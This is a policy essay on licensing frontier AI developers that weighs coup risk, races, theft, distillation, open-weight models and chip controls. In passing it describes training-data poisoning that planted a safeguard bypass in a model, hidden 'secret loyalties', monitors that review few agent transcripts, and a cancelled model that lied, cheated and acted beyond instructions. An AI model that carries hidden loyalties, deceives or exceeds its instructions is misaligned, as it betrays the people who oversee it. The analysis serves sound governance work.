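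### An illustration with four developers

The same question of how many developers the plotters need determines whether adding developers raises or lowers the risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each developer has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, meaning that plotters can use its best system. With four developers, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.9⁴ = 34 percent,

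while the chance that all four are compromised is

0.1⁴ = 0.01 percent.

Now add a 5 percent chance of a common cause that compromises all four at once. The chance that plotters control every developer rises to

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0001, or about 5 percent.

The common cause therefore makes that outcome about 500 times more likely. The table also covers the cases in between.

| Developers the plotters need, out of four | Chance if risks are independent | Chance with a 5% common cause |
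|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

A single developer with the same weaknesses would be compromised 10 percent of the time, or 14.5 percent with the common cause. If one compromised developer is enough for a coup, having four developers more than doubles the risk, with or without the common cause. If plotters need two, having four lowers the risk. If they need three, almost all the risk comes from the common cause, and adding more developers would hardly help.

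One developer is most likely to be enough for a coup if its models are far ahead, if attack is much easier than defence, or if the armed forces depend on that company alone. It is less likely to be enough if other developers are close behind and the plotters still need to win over many separate institutions.

In practice, rivals might stop some coup attempts but not others. If each developer had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, and a compromised single project always succeeded, four independent developers would be as safe as a single project if the uncompromised ones stopped about 71 percent of the attempts by a compromised one. Inspection by rivals could also make them equally safe by cutting each developer's chance of being compromised to 2.6 percent, which would lower the chance that at least one of the four was compromised to 10 percent. Nobody has good evidence for any of these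 probabilities, so the figures are useful mainly for seeing which improvements would matter.

Several developers could easily fail for the same reason. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher who put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way around the model's safeguards. The same tampering could affect several developers if they collect the same public code. Developers also buy from the same chip makers and hire from one another, and American developers answer to the same president.

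### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, refused a US government demand to let the military use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. The military had begun using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

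Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later, his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic's main rivals kept supplying the military. Shortly before the deadline, xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced a classified agreement on 27 February, the day of the deadline. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. He also said he had asked the Pentagon to offer every company the same terms. The agreement's limits relied heavily on existing law and department policy, which a government can change.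 After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. In April, Google reportedly accepted a classified contract that allowed any lawful government purpose.

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, as did Microsoft. But no large developer withheld its models to make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon gave up a capable supplier and spent months replacing it, but it did not have to go without frontier AI.

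This is evidence that competition does little to stop a government that needs only one willing supplier. It is weaker evidence about a coup. Hegseth was asking for lawful uses, and a company that agreed to those might still reject a plainly illegal order. The presence of several developers may also have helped Anthropic refuse, because it had many private customers and could afford to lose a contract. A single project funded by the government would have had nobody else to sell to.

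Courts have disagreed about how far the government can go against Anthropic. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the Pentagon may drop Claude but may not punish Anthropic by telling contractors to cut unrelated ties with it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under a separate 2018 law. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

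Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

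### When the president controls the licences

A licence could give a head of state more power over developers than Hegseth had. Anthropic lost its military business because of the supply-chain designation, but could keep training models and selling them to everyone else. If developers had needed federal licences, the government could have threatened Anthropic's whole business and those of all its competitors. A law meant to control AI companies could therefore become the common cause in the illustration.

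Forethought makes a related argument for having several developers. A president has limited time, so the fewer projects there are, the more closely each is likely to work with the White House. But a president can threaten a company's licence without working closely with it. If that threat raised the common risk in the illustration from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that plotters controlled all four developers would also be about 10 percent, and licensing eight developers instead of four would barely reduce it.

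Vague licence conditions would make this easier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot see. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had criticised the government in the press. An official could use the same argument to find that a company was not "fit and proper" to hold a licence.

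Supporters of licensing can reply that the US government already has strong powers over AI companies, as the designation and the June order against Fable 5 showed. A statute could restrict those powers. It could list the safety failures that justify revoking a license and state that refusing a government contract is never grounds for revocation. It could also require a court to approve a revocation before it takes effect, except in an emergency. An emergency suspension could expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it.

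These rules would help most against a president who still obeys courts. Someone carrying out a coup might ignore them, but employees, officials and soldiers could at least recognise an openly illegal order more easily.

### When one company gets far ahead

Rival developers offer little protection against a coup if one company gets far ahead of the others, which could happen once AI does most AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still set the overall direction and made the major decisions, but companies expect AI to be able to run the whole process in 2027 or 2028. They also expect that an early advantage could grow "into a durable lead in AI itself".

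Faster research makes the same delay more dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At double speed, a rival three months behind lacks progress that used to take six months. At ten times the old speed, it would lack progress that used to take two and a half years.

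The leaders may stay closer together, because competitors are automating their research too and every company needs computing power to run experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level on public rankings this autumn, even though AI was already doing much of their research. But even a few weeks of clear superiority might be enough for plotters if they could use that time to disable the other developers.

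### When companies join the plot

Several companies might also support the same coup. Their leaders could expect government contracts or protection from competitors in return, or could decide that one faction will win and try to join it early. The experiments on collusion suggest that four firms find it much easier to cooperate when they can talk, although they are not a close comparison to a coup.

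The main reply is that a plot involving more companies is harder to keep secret. Suppose 20 people at each participating company must know about the plot, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it. With one company, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. With four companies and 80 people, it rises to 55 percent. Companies would also have to trust one another not to take all the power after the coup, and no court could enforce their bargain.

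AI could weaken this protection as well. If agents did most of the work and only three people at each company needed to know, a plot involving all four companies would have an 11 percent chance of leaking, which is lower than the chance for a plot by 20 people at a single company.

### Bans on secret loyalties

A licence could make it illegal to build a secret loyalty into a model, whether a company's founder, an employee or a government official asked for it. Lawmakers could adapt the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this. Companies could still sell a model that openly serves its customer.

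A president could openly order AI systems that obey the president above the law, so the licence would need a separate ban on supplying them. American soldiers swear to support the Constitution, not a particular commander. The licence could similarly require developers to train models for government use to refuse to help anyone block an election, shut down a legislature or defy a final court order. The list of prohibited actions should be short and specific, because a model that made its own broad judgements about what was constitutional could obstruct a legitimate government.

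A ban would do little without ways to detect violations. Banerjee and Aarne recommend securing the infrastructure that developers use, auditing the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They doubt that market incentives alone will produce enough of this work. A licence could require developers to log every change to a model securely and have at least two people approve it, so that no employee could alter the model alone.

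They also recommend exercises in which intelligence agencies attack a developer's infrastructure and private security companies try to tamper with its models. These would be much better tests than a written promise. But intelligence agencies answer to the president, so a regulator worried about a presidential coup should also use testers chosen by Congress and send the results to both parties' congressional leaders.

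### Shared access for the branches of government

Exclusive access would be less dangerous if Congress, the courts and state governments could use models as capable as those available to the president. A licence could require developers to offer these institutions the same models on the same day and at the same price. Ten thousand accounts at $200 a month would cost $24 million a year. Training staff and adding secure computers would add to that, but the total would still be small for the federal government.

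If Congress relied on a company's ordinary servers for access to AI, an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline in June could cut it off during a constitutional crisis. Congress and the courts should have contracts with at least two developers and some computing capacity that the president does not control.

Wider access also has risks. A legislature has many users, some with poor security, and some capabilities that could help plotters could also help terrorists. Most staff would not need models that can design weapons or break into networks. A small security office in each branch could use the restricted capabilities for defence.

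### Protection for whistleblowers

An engineer who discovers a secret loyalty needs somewhere safe to report it. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but it mainly covers those working on safety risks. A licence could extend protection to everyone at the company, including contractors, and forbid non-disclosure agreements that prevent reports of serious crimes. Employees could report to the regulator, a congressional committee or an independent inspector, so that no single official could suppress a report.

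Some of the evidence would be classified, especially if the military had commissioned the model. The law would need to let employees show this evidence to cleared members of Congress from both parties without first asking permission from the agency they were accusing. A disgruntled employee or a competitor could file a false report to try to delay a launch. Investigators could look into claims quickly and privately, and the company could continue its work unless they found evidence of an immediate threat.

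Whistleblower protection will help less as companies automate. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and people review about 50 of them. If an AI's secret loyalty appears only in work nobody reads, no employee will be able to report it. A licence could require people to approve every major training run and to read a random sample of the agents' work, with enough reviewers that one manager could not control them all.

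### Limits on one company's lead

The last group of conditions would try to prevent a coup from succeeding with only one compromised developer. A regulator could require companies to report how much of their research AI performs and how much better their internal models are than the ones they sell. Pistillo and colleagues propose common measures for automated research, because companies now publish such figures only voluntarily and each uses its own measures. The regulator would then have some warning if one company was pulling ahead of the others.

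The government could require the leading developer to give vetted defenders early access to its best internal model, for example within 60 days. That would stop the company from keeping an exclusive advantage over the government's defenders for years. But if research became ten times faster, 60 days would bring as much progress as 20 months did before. The government would have to shorten the deadline as research accelerated, or require the company to pause whenever its internal models exceeded a set lead.

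Hadshar and Davidson suggest giving rivals cheap access, which would help keep the other developers close to the leader. This condition would be easier to enforce before a company had a decisive lead than afterwards. But it would reduce the reward for innovation, so companies would resist it, and a low limit could slow useful research.

Governments can limit their dependence on one company without changing how fast it develops models. They could cap any one developer's share of critical military and civilian systems at, say, a third, and use different suppliers for the systems that would have to work together in a coup. Each supplier would need to train its own model, because four contractors that built their products on one company's model would offer no more protection than a single developer if that model had a secret loyalty.

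## Whether the arrangement holds against races, theft and open-weight models

Companies with licences can still race each other. Thieves can copy their models, and developers abroad need no American licence. A standard that only licence holders obey may therefore do little to limit what others can build.

### Why close rivals cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team fears a disaster but still skimps on safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, so *e* measures how much the team minds losing.

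Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, and its expected payoff is then also about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking pays if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore keeps its safety level at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead, so that no rival has a reason to overtake it. If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.1, the safety level is 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.5, the leader could take every precaution.

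If a licence set a minimum safety level *m* for every team, the second team could not go below *m*, so the leader could raise its own safety to at least *m* + Δ without being overtaken. The table shows results for teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2, with *e* set to 0.5. The last column adds a minimum safety level of 0.8 to the original model.

| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows | Risk if everyone knows and the minimum is 0.8 |
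|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 23% | 2% |
| 3 | 0% | 32% | 3% |
| 4 | 0% | 39% | 4% |
| 6 | 33% | 50% | 5% |

These percentages show why a company might welcome a rule it would not follow alone. The rule protects it from rivals that would take more risk. The percentages are not forecasts, since the model has a single winner and each team chooses its safety level only once.

The minimum safety level is much less effective if one team ignores it. Suppose the leader's closest rival is an unlicensed team only 0.3 behind. Without a minimum, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.6, which carries a 40 percent risk. If the law held the leader to 0.8, the unlicensed team could win with a safety level just below 0.5, and the risk would rise to about 50 percent. A strict licence is therefore safer when unlicensed teams are well behind.

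### When companies can watch each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams usually take more risk when they know more about each other, which seems to be a reason against the disclosure that most licensing plans require. But teams in that model cannot respond to what a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that research. If the risk is low, the firms only race. If it is intermediate, either racing or holding back can last, and if it is high, only holding back can.

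Two evenly matched firms earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here λ is the yearly risk of disaster from racing, *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow when they race. If profits would grow 8 percent a year and safety research moves at half speed, the firms gain by holding back only if the risk is at least 4 percent a year. At 3 percent, they would still race. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a regulator that counted everyone's losses would step in much earlier.

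Holding back gets harder if a firm can hide its best model for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In their earlier *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that if firms trust each other's rationality too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Both results support inspecting models that companies use internally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe is. A company may well see no point in waiting if it expects its rival to cause the same disaster anyway.

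### What companies have done under competition

The real-world evidence is mixed. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce the change publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because it saw little use in stopping while competitors went ahead. Both changes closely fit the racing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals, and finds little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

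On 28 September 2026, however, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped a major release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, although no law required it to do so. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and did more than it had been asked to do without checking first (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

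Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI less than it might have. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, so it had new products to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers also dislike a model that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to cancel it. A harder test would be whether a company would cancel a model that customers loved but that could help someone build a biological weapon.

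Under licensing, a company that held back a deceptive model would lose less ground to rivals, because a rival with an equally deceptive model would have to hold it back too. But companies could still compete by neglecting anything the regulator did not measure. For example, if the regulator tested for deception but not security, a company in a hurry would spend less on security.

### Protecting several companies from theft

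Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it or obtaining a licence. The thief needs only the model's basic design and enough computing power, and can remove its safeguards. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five levels of security. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from such an operation, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and install.

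The leading companies are still far from level 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report of 4 December that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in August Anthropic had said that its safeguards did not cover state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, so security seems to have improved much more slowly than the models.

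Many of RAND's recommendations are simple, such as keeping few copies of the weights, letting few people near them, and paying skilled outsiders to try to steal them. Another is to physically limit how fast data can leave the building. Even if a thief used the whole of a 10-megabit-per-second connection, copying out 2 terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days, which would give the company time to notice.

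A thief has more chances to steal a model when several companies have one. If each of four companies had an independent 20 percent chance of losing a model over some period, the chance of at least one theft would be 59 percent. A single project with the same security would have a 20 percent chance. To match that, each of the four would have to cut its own chance to about 5 percent. A thief would also pick the worst-protected company, but that company may have an older or weaker model, so the theft might matter less.

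A single project would probably be easier to guard, although Forethought points out that China might try harder to steal from it. The government might also be able to protect several companies well, especially if there were only three or four. Nobody has shown that it could do this for even one company without slowing the company's research.

Keeping research methods secret is harder, because a spy can learn an important idea from a conversation or a screen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways for such ideas to leak. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Someone who learned two years' worth of those improvements could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing.

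Their main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people know everything. Separate companies may have an advantage here, because a spy inside one company learns that company's methods, while a spy high up in a merged project could learn everyone's. Staff moving between companies weakens this protection, and regular technical meetings between licence holders would too.

Security measures such as isolated buildings, strict vetting and limits on researchers' travel slow a company down, so a company that adopts them when its rivals don't may fall behind in the race. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more on security and should be required to. A licence could hold all of them to the same level of security, with government help to reach the highest levels.

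### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A developer can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers are most useful when they include the reasoning, because the weaker model can then learn how to solve a problem as well as its solution.

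This can be very cheap. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a piece of text, often part of a word) come to 20 billion tokens, which would cost $200,000 at $10 per million. The developer still needs a good model of its own and the computing power to train it, but it saves itself a great deal of research.

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The targets were Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, also calls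 it an attack.

A licence could require companies to verify large customers, share information about suspicious accounts and hide their models' detailed reasoning. These measures would make distillation harder but probably not stop it, because a developer can spread its questions over thousands of accounts, where they can look much like ordinary business use.

The effect of any slowdown also depends on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If they rely on it heavily, they would slow down when the American leaders did, because they would have no better model to learn from. Otherwise, they could use the time to catch up. In a November Reuters report, an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view suggests that a long American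 slowdown would be risky without China's cooperation.

### What a few months are worth

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the leading public ones, and most come from China. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the United States. If an American regulator blocked the release of a dangerous model, anyone might be able to download an equally capable foreign one within months.

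American companies already use Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to customise and good. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models. A licence that made American developers stop releasing weights would make it harder to build up those American models, and could send more customers to Chinese ones.

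Supporters of licensing reply that even a short delay can prevent harm. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access need four months to fix most of them. If attackers get a similar model after six months, few of those flaws will remain. If they get it after three, they have one month to exploit the flaws before most are fixed, instead of four. The six-to-seven-month lag that Barry found for hacking skills would be long enough in this example, but the three-month lag for general ability would not.

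This argument is weaker for dangers that take years to prepare for. A three-month delay would do little to help a government stockpile vaccines or protective equipment against engineered diseases. A delay also helps only if defenders use it, and many hospitals and small businesses take months to install software updates.

Licensing could do more to limit large-scale use. One person can run a downloaded model on a few machines, but running 10,000 agents at once takes a data centre. The government could forbid cloud companies from hosting dangerous models that had not passed its tests. That would stop many legitimate businesses and some criminals, but not a foreign government with its own data centres.

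### Enforcing a licence through chips

A regulator can find a large training run more easily than a copied file. Training with 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A developer would struggle to hide that many chips or the electricity they use. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, fewer than for any of the sensitive nuclear goods he compares them with. He would let a company acquire this much computing power only if it followed the rules on frontier training.

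Belfield suggests that companies notify the government before each frontier run and that auditors receive regular reports on how large data centres use their chips. Auditors could check these reports without seeing the data or the model, by sending mathematical puzzles to chips at random. A chip that answered too slowly might be busy with an undeclared training run.

Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes building controls into chips. Servers in known places could check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. With metered permission, a chip would perform only a set amount of computing before needing a new digital permit. The regulator could stop a run by not issuing the next permit, without sending anyone to the building.

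| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced chips | In force in the United States | Smuggling, and chips made in China |
| Reports of large training runs | The EU requires notice above 10^25 operations, but no general US federal duty exists | A developer can lie or stay just below the threshold |
| Audits of how data centres use chips | Proposed | Auditors need to know where the chips are |
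| Location checks | Nvidia has built optional software, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require checks on exported chips | Owners may tamper with chips, and older chips may lack the feature |
| Metered permission to compute | Proposed | One authority could switch off everyone's computing |

The export controls reach some foreign developers that a domestic licence cannot. Since November 2026 they have also covered overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. But the controls only limit how much computing power a developer gets and do not check whether its models are safe. Belfield would sell advanced chips only to countries whose regulation had passed an international inspection. China could refuse inspection and rely on its own chips, though its developers would probably progress more slowly.

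Keep the Future Human argues that current chips already have the hardware needed for a first version of the controls it proposes, since phones and some computers use similar features to block unapproved software. But engineers would have to secure the system against owners with physical access to the chips, and governments would have to agree on who issues the permits. If a president controlled the permits, metering would be an even more dangerous power than revoking a licence, because it would take effect at once.

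Hardware controls also weaken as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a training run that takes 32,000 chips today will take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. Narayanan and Kapoor warned of this in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A regulator could keep its threshold at 10^26 operations and let older capabilities spread, or lower it every year and monitor many more data centres, which at 500 chips would include those of universities and medium-sized companies.
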